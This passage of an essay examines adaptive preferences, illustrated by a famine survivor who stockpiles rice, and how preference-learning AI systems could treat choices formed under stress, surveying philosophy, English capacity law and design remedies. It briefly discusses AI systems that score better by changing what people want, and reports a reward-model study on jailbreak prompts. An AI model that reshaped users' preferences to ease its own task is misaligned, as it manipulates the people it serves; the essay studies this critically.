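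It is also hard to say when a painful or emotional state has hindered a choice. Harsanyi mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Severe pain can impair judgement, but few people would say it impaired Freud's decision to refuse the drugs.

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more demanding test, which a desire passes if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. This is more like treating a phobia than correcting a mistake, because a person can know for years that a spider is harmless before the fear fades. Unlike the improvements in coherent extrapolated volition, such exposure could therefore wear down Mara's fear even if she didn't first want to lose it.

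However, the harder a preference is to shift, the more likely it is to pass the test. In the earlier example, permanent fear adds 3 to the value of Mara's food, and she would prefer a visit once that addition fell below 1. If each session of reviewing the facts reduced it by 20%, five sessions would be enough. If each reduced it by only 2%, she would need 55. If the sessions didn't reduce it at all, Brandt's test would count her preference as rational, although a fear that no evidence can reduce sounds more like an injury than a considered view.

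Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise a broader habit in economics of treating every departure from rational-choice theory as a mistake and then trying to reconstruct the preferences underneath. As their title suggests, the habit assumes that there is a rational agent inside each person. A calm Mara who would rather take the train may be only a designer's guess about who that agent is.

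### Looking at how the preference began

The social theorist Jon Elster judged a preference by how it formed. His model is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they were sour anyway. Begon explains in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that Elster objected to such preferences because they form "behind our backs" when our options shrink. A fox who deliberately taught himself to enjoy lower-hanging fruit would not have a distorted preference by this standard.

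The fable fits Mara's indifference to visits better than her stockpiling, since she couldn't get enough food and came to want it more.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that the test counts far too many preferences as distorted. People often give up childhood ambitions without knowing why, and nobody thinks this casts doubt on their commitment to the careers they chose instead. Ben Colburn's narrower version, which Begon adopts for questions about a person's own well-being, picks out only preferences whose real cause has to stay hidden from the person, because they would not accept it as a reason. Suppose a woman gave up on becoming a scientist because a sexist teacher quietly undermined her. She doesn't believe that women are bad at science, so when she finds out what happened, she can no longer explain her choice in a way she accepts. If she had given up because she lacked the talent,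 she could learn this and remain happy with her decision.

Mara passes this test on food, because she knows why she stores it and still thinks that having gone hungry is an excellent reason. She might fail on visits. She may say that her sister talks too much and the journey is tiring, but if she realised that she only started thinking so when she could no longer afford the fare, she might want to visit again. Colburn's test therefore casts doubt on her seemingly ordinary indifference to visits, but not on her habit of storing food, which looked most like a distortion.

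It also clears some people whom most critics would want to help. A woman who has absorbed a full set of sexist beliefs may know why she accepts having no say in politics, and may think the reason is good. Begon accepts that such a woman can be rational and can judge her own interests reliably in her current circumstances, but denies that this makes her treatment just.

Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, looks for a clear disconnect between a preference and the rest of a person's life, including what makes them anxious or afraid. This test might identify a battered woman's stated wish to stay with her partner as distorted. Begon replies that many women who have accepted milder forms of sexism feel no such conflict, and that people can be anxious about things they do want, as new parents often are. In Mara's case, the result of Barnes's test would depend on whether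 buying rice calms her or makes her more fearful.

### Looking at what the preference does to a life

A preference can be sincere, informed and conscious but still be bad for the person who has it. Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and proposes a list of things central to the quality of a human life. She acknowledges that many women throughout history have not wanted some of these things for themselves.

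Khader also judges adaptive preferences by well-being. In Khader's definition, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we believe that people might be persuaded to change it if they examined it and experienced better conditions.

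Mara clearly meets the second condition. Whether she meets the first depends on what she gives up for the rice. She can probably flourish with fewer visits to her sister, but not if she skips her heart medicine to pay for rice. The third condition is harder to apply. Mara has experienced better conditions since the shops filled up, and she still stockpiles, though perhaps nobody has ever talked with her about it. If no conversation could change her mind, her preference would fall outside the definition, however much harm it did.

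This standard works well for severe deprivation, because people with very different tastes can agree that going without medicine is bad. It is much less helpful for choosing between two decent ways to spend a small budget. A designer who used it to make that choice would probably be imposing a view about how often sisters should meet.

### Asking her

The remaining standard is Mara's own verdict. Some philosophers use this standard to defend adaptive preferences in general. They argue that many are perfectly rational, and that a preference is good or bad depending on whether the person approves of it on reflection. On this view, a man who came to love his home town because he could never afford to leave has nothing to correct, as long as he is glad that he loves it.

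It is hard to say how much reflection is enough. A moment's thought is too little, because people can think about contradictory preferences and still approve of them. But if the standard were full knowledge of every alternative, almost nobody's preferences would qualify. Mara also reflects while she is still afraid, as she would in coherent extrapolated volition.

The answer also depends on when the question is asked, because some experiences change what is good for a person by changing what she cares about. Before the shortage, it would have been better for Mara never to go hungry or come to care about a full larder. Now that she does care, she may be better off having one. That the shortage harmed her therefore doesn't show that serving the preference it left behind would harm her further. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing famines should consider Mara as she was before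 the shortage, but her household assistant works for her as she is now.

The table shows how the standards apply to three versions of the case.

| Standard | She overestimates the risk | She values a full larder | She lost interest in visits she couldn't make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi: informed and genuine | Mistaken | Sound, if she has thought it over | Sound, unless she is deceiving herself |
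| Brandt: survives vivid facts | Fails if the facts wear it down | Passes if it lasts | Fails if reminders revive the wish |
| Colburn: no hidden cause she would reject | Passes, because she knows she is afraid of hunger | Passes | Probably fails |
| Khader: basic flourishing | Adaptive only if it costs her something basic | Adaptive only if it costs her something basic | Adaptive only if she is left isolated |
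| Her own endorsement | Fails once she learns the odds, if she then disowns it | Passes | Depends on what she says when she learns the cause |

If Mara simply values a full larder, her preference isn't clearly distorted under any of the standards, unless the rice leaves her without something basic. Yet the garbage-in argument depends most on this version of her, because good information would help the first version and a frank conversation might help the third.

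### When does an origin count against a value?

Many people will still feel that two years of hunger are a bad source of values, whatever Mara says about them now. Dale and Saad illustrate this intuition with an example in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. This kind of argument needs two claims: that a certain process caused the belief, and that the process doesn't track the truth.

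In Mara's case, the first claim is easier to establish than the second, because her hunger is evidence of how likely shortages are. Suppose half of all countries have a 20% chance each year that a shortage will begin, the other half have a 2% chance, and Mara doesn't know which kind she lives in. Her best estimate of the yearly risk is 11%. Then a shortage begins. This is ten times as likely in a risky country, so there is now a 91% chance that she lives in one, and her estimate should rise to about 18%. Five years without a new shortage should lower it only to about 16%.

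A pill would have given Mara the same belief in either kind of country. If she lives in a safe one, an estimate of 16% is far too high, but the error comes from bad luck, not bad reasoning. The evidence in the example wouldn't justify an estimate of 30%, though, so her history supports only part of her fear and gives reason to doubt the rest.

A value is harder to debunk than a belief, because it is less clear what a value could be wrong about. Dale and Saad point out that nobody can debunk the rules of etiquette by showing where they came from, since our attitudes determine what good manners are, and a different history would have produced different manners. If what is good for Mara depends on her attitudes in the same way, the shortage changed what is good for her rather than hiding it from her.

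They also show why this defence is incomplete. Suppose a moral claim holds only if people would still accept it after reflecting with full information. If learning the origins of the belief that wasting food is always wrong would lead people to reject it on reflection, then evidence about those origins is evidence against the belief. On this view, Mara's history counts against her preference only if it would affect her own reflection, so the question is again what she would accept as a reason.

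An argument from origins can also rule out too many preferences. Dale and Saad find arguments against whole domains of value less plausible than arguments against particular values. A man who has never missed a meal is relaxed about food because his shops were always full. If being caused by circumstances were enough to disqualify a preference, his would be disqualified too. Some philosophers therefore conclude that if adaptive preferences are a problem, the problem can't be that they are adaptations.

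Arguments from origins can help decide whose preferences an AI should consult, but Dale and Saad note that they can count for or against leaving people out. If prejudice against outsiders had thoroughly shaped some people's preferences, that might be a reason to leave those people out. But a rule for leaving people out can also have a suspect origin. A designer who discounts the fears of people who have gone hungry should ask whether she would have written the same rule if she had gone hungry herself.

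### The case for trusting people who have suffered

If hardship can teach people things, comfort distorts judgement too, and the people with the strongest fears often have the most to lose, then filtering out distress would make a system less accurate and less fair, and the garbage-in argument would be bad advice.

The earlier examples of Mara and the woman in labour who learns how much it hurts illustrate the first point. Hardship can also change people in ways most of us would welcome, and some studies have found that people who have lived through war cooperate more.

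The best evidence for the second point comes from disability. Many people without disabilities think that becoming disabled would be one of the worst things that could happen to them. But according to Begon, growing evidence suggests that disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. One explanation is that disabled people have adapted to a bad situation. Another is that non-disabled people are imagining a life they know little about. Anyone who assumes the first explanation is treating the judgment of people with less experience of disability as the standard, without arguing for it.

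Even given this evidence, disabled people may be wrong about some things. A woman who values her life as a deaf person is an authority on whether she values it, but her valuing it isn't enough to show that she is no worse off than she would have been with hearing. Similarly, Mara knows how much she likes a full larder, but she may not know whether she would be happier visiting her sister every month, because she hasn't tried it lately.

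Barnes warns that people who misapply the idea of adaptive preferences can entrench their existing biases. For example, suppose a town is voting on whether to keep an emergency grain reserve. One in five residents has lived through a shortage, and 90% of them want the reserve, compared with 45% of everyone else. The reserve wins with 54% of the vote. If a system treats the survivors' answers as distorted and gives them a quarter of the normal weight, support falls to 48% and the reserve loses, even though the survivors are the only residents who know what the town would be like without it.

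Begon thinks ignoring hardship would also be a mistake. Officials who took every statement of contentment at face value could leave an injustice in place because nobody complains about it, or treat an abused woman's wish to stay with her partner as a sign that all is well. She proposes asking what we want to use the preference for. Suppose a disabled student decides against university because the universities near her are unwelcoming and hard to get around. Her choice is rational, and an adviser who wants to help her this year should respect it. But a government that took her choice as proof that disabled people don't want degrees would make a serious mistake.

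Her choice differs from her preference, since she might love to go to a properly accessible university. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) makes a related point about poor women in developing countries. A woman can choose the best of several bad options, and even be cheerful about it, while preferring something that nobody has offered her. Critics say that preference-based theories of well-being can't explain what is wrong with these women's lives, because the women have adapted to deprivation. The article replies that the critics rely on a questionable idea of what a preference is.

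Mara's assistant can use her shopping record to judge fairly well what she wants this week. The same record would be a poor guide for a planning system deciding whether to run trains to the towns where famine survivors live, because their low ticket sales may reflect only what they learned to do without.

### How law and medicine handle it

Doctors and judges often have to decide whether to follow a person's wishes before anybody has settled these arguments. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 starts from the assumption that an adult can decide for herself. To overturn it, an assessor has to show that, for a particular decision at a particular time, she can't do at least one of four things:

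1. understand the relevant information
2. retain it for long enough to decide
3. use or weigh it
4. communicate a decision.

The assessor must also show that the cause is a temporary or permanent impairment of, or disturbance in, the functioning of her mind or brain. An unwise decision is not enough by itself, and others must first take all practicable steps to help her decide.

From what we know of her, Mara would pass the test. She can understand a food supply forecast, remember it, weigh rice against a train fare and say which she wants. She might fail at the third step, weighing, if the sight of a half-empty shelf frightened her so much that she couldn't take the forecast into account. A diagnosis of trauma wouldn't be enough to fail her, because the assessor would still have to show that the trauma prevented her from making this decision. The assessor judges how a person makes the decision,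 regardless of how her preference was formed.

Even if Mara were found to lack capacity, whoever decided for her would still have to consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values when working out her best interests. They would also have to consider whether she was likely to regain capacity, since she might be able to make the decision herself if it could wait.

A learning system could adopt much of this. It could presume that people are competent, judge one decision at a time, and offer help before correcting anyone. The weighing test is harder to copy. An assessor can ask Mara to explain her reasoning, but a system with only her receipts can't tell whether she considered the forecast and rejected it or was too frightened to consider it.

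People whose condition comes and goes can plan for their own bad judgement. Someone with bipolar disorder may have manic episodes in which she feels wonderful, spends her savings and refuses treatment. While she is well, she can write a self-binding directive, an instruction to treat her during an episode even if she objects. It has some authority over her later refusal because she has experienced both states and regards one as an illness. The Mental Capacity Act doesn't by itself make such a request binding, since it allows people to refuse a specified treatment in advance but not to insist on one.

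A person who panic buys could leave similar instructions with her assistant. For Mara, it isn't clear who should write them, because she has never been free of the fear since she learned what hunger is like. If she wrote them today, she might tell the assistant to keep buying rice even if she later became careless enough to ask it to stop.

When a depressed patient refuses treatment that would keep her alive, hopelessness may have reduced the value she places on living, or she may object for the same reasons as many people who aren't depressed. If there is time, doctors can treat the depression and ask her again. If her answer changes as her mood improves, the depression was probably influencing her refusal. If she still refuses, the refusal looks much more like her own view.

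This repeats the comparison between calm and fearful weeks, except that a treatment brings about the calm. It works only if doctors can tell that the patient has recovered without looking at the decision in dispute. A questionnaire about sleep, appetite and mood can show this without mentioning life support. For Mara, the main sign that she hasn't recovered from the shortage may be the stockpile. If her doctors considered her recovered only when she stopped buying rice, a recovered Mara would prefer the train by definition, and the test couldn't show whether the shortage had distorted her preference.

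Dementia is different because the earlier person won't come back. Suppose a retired teacher, while competent, writes that she doesn't want life-saving treatment once she can no longer recognise her family. Years later she doesn't recognise them, but she is cheerful, enjoys music and looks forward to lunch. Then she catches pneumonia. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for honouring wishes like her earlier one because they express a person's convictions about her life as a whole, and someone with advanced dementia can no longer form or revise such convictions. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, argued that the patient's current interests should come first, partly because she could not have known beforehand what life with dementia would be like for her.

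Neither Dworkin nor Dresser gives much support to a critic who wants Mara's priorities from before the shortage to prevail. Dworkin's argument for the earlier self applies only if the later self can no longer think about her life as a whole, and Mara still can. Dresser's doubt about the earlier self also applies to Mara, because when she would have spent the money on train tickets, she had never gone hungry.

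## What could designers do about it?

People already use systems that learn from them, so designers have to act before philosophers agree about Mara. They can change when a system asks people what they want, what it records about their state, and what kind of question it asks. They can also rely on shared standards, improve people's circumstances first, or build systems that never treat what they have learned as final. Most of these remedies work better for passing panic than for lasting fear.

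| Remedy | Preference expressed under stress | Preference formed under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Ask at a better time | Helps if the stress passes | Doesn't reach it |
| Record the person's state | Helps if most of the records are right | Shows that people differ, but not whom to follow |
| Ask about values instead of choices | Helps | May reach it, if the person comes to see another value as wiser |
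| Follow norms instead of preferences | Helps | Reaches it by giving the preference less authority |
| Improve the conditions | Helps | Reaches it if the person comes to feel safe |
| Keep the target provisional | Limits the damage | Limits the damage but doesn't correct the preference |

### Ask at a better time

If Mara places an unusually large order, her assistant could hold it for three days and then check that she still wants it. If she was only panic buying, she would probably cancel. She could choose the length of the delay herself while calm, much like someone writing a self-binding directive. The assistant could also plan next month's budget with her on a quiet evening instead of in a shop with half-empty shelves.

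The evidence for delay is indirect. The hydrocortisone trial suggested that impatience fades within a few hours, but no system learned from those choices. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* cites a study by Kirk and colleagues in which the preferences people showed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey. That suggests the setting matters, but it doesn't show which setting gives the better answer.

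Asking the same question more than once removes some random error. In the kidney experiment, people changed their answer up to about 20% of the time when they saw the same pair again. If each answer independently had an 11% chance of being a slip, answers would change about 20% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers would then cut the chance of a wrong result from 11% to between 3% and 4%.

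But asking repeatedly makes the result worse if the distorted answer is the more common one. When Mara is afraid in half the weeks, and fear makes food more valuable to her, she chooses the visit 43% of the time. If the assistant asked in three separate weeks and went with her majority answer, it would choose the visit only 39% of the time.

Asking people to choose can also change what they prefer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak. So if Mara barely prefers rice the first time she chooses it, she may feel surer by the third.

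Delay can also harm people when the need is real. A woman in labour who asks for pain relief should not have to wait three days to confirm her request. And if Mara's fear never lifts, waiting won't give the assistant a better time to ask.

### Record the person's state

A system could instead keep the frightened choices but label them, so that the assistant could plan Mara's budget from her calm weeks.

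The labels don't have to be perfect. Suppose half of the weeks are fearful and the assistant labels 80% of weeks correctly. In the weeks it labels calm, Mara chooses the visit 61% of the time, so it infers an advantage of about 0.44 for the visit. This is below the true calm value of 1, but the ranking is right, and stays right as long as more than about 62% of the labels are correct. The labels could come from Mara herself or from signs such as sleep and heart rate, but anyone who obtained them would also know when she was easiest to sell to.

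Often nobody has recorded the raters' state. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed how reward models combine conflicting ratings when context is hidden, also developed a way to detect the conflict. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of the usual single score, and the range is wide where raters seem to be judging by different standards. More data doesn't make the range disappear, because the range represents disagreement instead of a lack of evidence.

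The researchers tested this on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from their jailbreak experiment. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers themselves. In one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings alone, but only 0.53 when they mixed the two without labels. The method detected that something was missing from the data but could not identify what it was.

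A developer can then train cautiously by judging each answer near the bottom of its range of scores. With one version of this method, the model preferred the harmful reply on 13% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This is good evidence that modelling disagreement can prevent some harm, but the raters disagreed because they had different instructions, and the experiment did not vary how frightened or tired they were.

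Caution is also less clearly helpful for Mara. Suppose a visit is always worth 2 to her, and food is worth 1 when she is calm and 4 when she is afraid. A cautious assistant compares the lowest values, 2 and 1, and picks the visit. Suppose instead that food is always worth 1, and that fear lowers the value of a visit from 2 to −1 because she dreads leaving the house. The cautious assistant now picks the food. Mara would make the same choices in both cases, because her choices depend only on the difference between the two values. To tell the cases apart, the assistant would need to compare both options with a third that fear doesn't affect.

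If the fear is permanent, Mara's own record contains no disagreement to detect. A system that learned from many people could find that famine survivors want more food than others do, but someone would still have to decide whether to treat this preference as a distortion or as something they learned from experience.

### Ask what matters, not what to choose

Mara's assistant could also ask why she wants the rice. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. If you are picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, you need it to be open, but you might value it being quiet enough to talk.

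Their procedure has three steps.

1. A chatbot interviews each person about a difficult situation. If someone answers with a slogan, it asks about choices they have made, or about people they admire, and what those people pay attention to. It then writes a short card describing the value, which the person can edit.
2. A language model writes stories about someone who moves from one value to another in that situation. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser. One value counts as wiser than another if a person who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, because it clarifies what mattered or balances it with something else.
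3. Where most participants agree, the system draws an arrow from the first value to the wiser one. The result is a moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser in which situations.

Mara might say she stores food because she wants to be able to feed anyone who comes to her door. A story could then describe a woman who stored food to protect her family and came to feel that protecting them also meant spending time with them. If Mara agreed that this woman had become wiser, the assistant could suggest a visit for a reason Mara accepts. This could change a preference she formed under stress without anyone telling her it was distorted.

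Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions for a chatbot: a Christian girl's request for advice about abortion, a parent's question about a disobedient son, or a question about what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final position of their value was fair. The method also scored higher on the researchers' survey questions than a rival process in which people vote on written principles.

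These results are impressive for such divisive questions, but they measure whether people liked the process, and a frightened person may feel well represented by a card that describes her fear.

The researchers also checked whether relevant experience counted. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations was helping someone make an informed choice of her own. As the system included more participants' votes, this value rose towards the top of the graph under a ranking that gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked values, but it slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted direct votes. A similar graph about food might let famine survivors' values rise instead of filtering them out. However, this was one value on one question, and it came up in only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%).

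The stories are the weakest part of the trial. The researchers told GPT-4 to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. If GPT-4 mostly wrote about anxious people learning to relax, the graph would probably point towards relaxation. The researchers also left training a model on the graph for later work, so the trial can't show how an assistant trained on it would treat people.

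Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) generalise the idea in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a paper co-written by all three designers of the moral graph. They argue that preferences don't carry the information needed to filter out distorted ones, so somebody has to bring in an outside standard to decide which conditions disqualify a choice, or how much information is enough. They want systems to represent values together with the reasons behind them, but say this approach is still mostly theoretical.

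### Rely on norms instead of preferences

If an outside standard is unavoidable, designers could state it openly and train systems on it directly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes standards that fit an AI's role. It notes that raters for chat assistants often apply such standards already, judging whether an answer is helpful or truthful rather than whether they would enjoy it. A tired rater can still misjudge an answer, but her own wants affect the rating less, and another rater can check it against the same instructions.

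The paper suggests that a general assistant should aim to be like a good human assistant, who doesn't assume she knows what people want or pretend to know the best answer when a choice is hard. An assistant like this would buy the rice Mara asks for, but it would also tell her how many visits she misses because of the stockpile and keep mentioning train tickets. It could do all this without knowing whether the shortage distorted her preference.

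I find this the most attractive remedy for Mara, but the ideal leaves some hard cases unresolved. A good assistant should also put a person's values ahead of her immediate requests, so a designer could use the ideal to justify refusing to buy the rice. The paper acknowledges that social norms can be oppressive, and it leaves the choice of standards to society.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* recommends a more formal version called prescriptive alignment, which aligns an AI with stated principles instead of observed behaviour. One such principle is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. People generally accept this rule but often break it, especially when they face many options. A system can enforce it by inferring the preferences that a person's answers imply instead of asking about them. If Mara prefers rice to a train ticket and the train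 ticket to a new coat, the system records that she prefers rice to the coat.

This guarantees consistency but not accuracy. If Mara gave the first answer in a panic, the system would never ask her to choose between rice and the coat, so she would lose a chance to contradict herself.

The paper's evidence comes from a test of two ways of generating text with GPT-2 XL, an old language model. One scored higher on a measure, built from stated principles, of how well text fits the prompt and avoids repetition. The other produced text more like samples of human writing. Human judges preferred the first method's text by 66% to 34% for coherence and 59% to 41% for fluency. So copying what people do isn't always the best way to give them what they want. But the test concerned writing quality, and the researchers still relied on observed human preferences to decide which method was better.

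Some AI companies already train on published principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model compares possible answers using a written list of principles, and OpenAI has a document called the Model Spec. Written principles keep one rater's bad afternoon from affecting the comparison, but they can be very vague. Klingefjord and colleagues quote one from a public version of Anthropic's process that tells the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Two sensible principles can also conflict. A model told to respect Mara's choices and protect her well-being would have to weigh one against the other using whatever it had learned from people's writing and ratings.

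People who write norms may be under pressure too. Unlike a rater, they can spend months on a rule, consult other people and revise it once they are rested. But a company racing a competitor may write its rules in a hurry, and a government may write them just after a disaster. If a parliament that had been through a famine required every household assistant to keep a year's food in stock, everyone would have to act on Mara's fear, including people who had never felt it.

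People who write rules in comfortable circumstances can make the opposite mistake. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a study by Bergman and colleagues in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI. Their rules differed from the developers' rules, partly because of histories of oppression. Inviting more people to write the rules would help, but Li warns that this could worsen existing inequalities, since some communities have better means of taking part. The people under the most strain may also have the least time to take part. As a modest safeguard, designers could publish who wrote each rule and in what circumstances, and make any rule written during a crisis expire unless its authors renew it after the crisis.

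### Improve the conditions first

The most direct remedy is to make people's lives less frightening. In the earlier example, Mara's food had an insurance value of 3, whether she overestimated the risk or valued a full larder. If the government built a grain reserve that would feed her through any shortage, and she trusted it, the insurance value would fall to zero in both cases. Food would then be worth 1 to her and a visit would be worth 2, so she would take the train.

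So this remedy works even if nobody finds out which explanation is true. It wouldn't affect someone who loves full shelves for their own sake, and Mara might need years to trust the reserve. It is also expensive, and most people who build household assistants couldn't carry it out. They could at least give their own raters shorter shifts and better pay.

Some proposals would improve the conditions much further. Indirect normativity means giving an AI a procedure for finding its goal instead of the goal itself. Coherent extrapolated volition is one example. Another would have the AI work out what a person would conclude after thinking in safety for a very long time. In a long reflection, real people would do the thinking. Humanity would first protect itself from catastrophe, then take as long as it needed to decide what to do with the future.

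Either would give Mara, or a model of her, many calm years. Her fear might fade, or she might spend the time finding better reasons for it, as in the second rule of the toy model. Somebody would also have to keep everyone safe in the meantime, and whoever did could influence what people ended up wanting.

Ordinary software already has this kind of influence. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 US election, people who left Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. So a system that learns from people may partly be learning from its own effects on them. It may even score better by changing what they want, as in the earlier example of an obsession that is easy to satisfy.

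Kanwal and Tran's response, constructive alignment, treats the forming of preferences as part of the task. They think AI will inevitably influence what people want, so they propose limits on how:

- The assistant shouldn't create too much conflict between Mara's immediate wants and her longer-term goals, identity and values.
- At the end of the period, Mara shouldn't regret what the assistant did.
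- Her preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have been without the assistant.
- The assistant shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limits work only in combination. An assistant that made Mara twice as afraid could satisfy the second limit, because by the end she would be grateful for all the rice. The third limit is meant to prevent this. It compares Mara's expected preferences with and without the assistant at each moment, and caps both the largest gap and the sum of the gaps.

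Unfortunately, the same limit also preserves fears Mara already has. If permanent fear makes food worth 4 to her, and the assistant may never move that value by more than 1, it can lower it only to 3. She would still choose food over a visit worth 2. The limit on the sum also counts a lasting change again at each measurement. If that limit were 12 and the assistant measured the gap monthly, a helpful change of 1 would use it up in a year, even if Mara was delighted with the change.

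Kanwal and Tran recognise part of this problem. They write that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention isn't enough when their existing preferences reflect harms such as addiction, discrimination or violence. In those cases, they say, intervention may be necessary. They don't claim to have a complete solution. The limits they propose are a mathematical sketch that nobody has tried on real users, and they leave open how to measure a preference and how large each limit should be.

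### Keep the target provisional

Even if none of these methods can show what Mara wants, the assistant can avoid acting as though it knew. It could stick to limited tasks. A program that only finds the cheapest rice may waste some of her money, but it has no authority to cut her travel budget. It could also prefer actions that are easy to undo, such as buying a month's food instead of signing a five-year contract.

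An assistant that remains uncertain has a reason to keep testing its conclusions. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that food is really worth 4 to Mara and a 40% chance that it is worth 1. A visit is worth 2 either way. Food is worth 2.8 on average, so an assistant that followed only that figure would buy food every week, for an expected total of about 146 a year.

Now suppose the assistant books four visits first, and Mara's reaction reveals which value is correct. The visits are worth 8, and the assistant would then choose correctly for the remaining 48 weeks, adding an expected value of about 154. The year would be worth about 162, so the experiment would be well worth running. If her reaction revealed nothing, the four visits would have left her only about 3 worse off.

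This works only if something could reveal the answer. If Mara's preference formed under stress, she may enjoy the visits and still want the rice more, which would leave the assistant as unsure as before. It could then limit itself to actions that are at least as good as doing nothing under every plausible account of her wishes. Kanwal and Tran describe a strict rule of this kind by Carroll and colleagues. For instance, the assistant could find the same rice at a lower price and put the savings towards a train ticket, which Mara would welcome whether she was calm or fearful.

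Such opportunities soon run out, and Kanwal and Tran note that the rule would then often recommend doing nothing. Doing nothing is a sensible default for a powerful system that might otherwise rearrange people's lives, but it can also be hard to undo. If the assistant leaves Mara's habits alone for ten years, her sister may stop inviting her.
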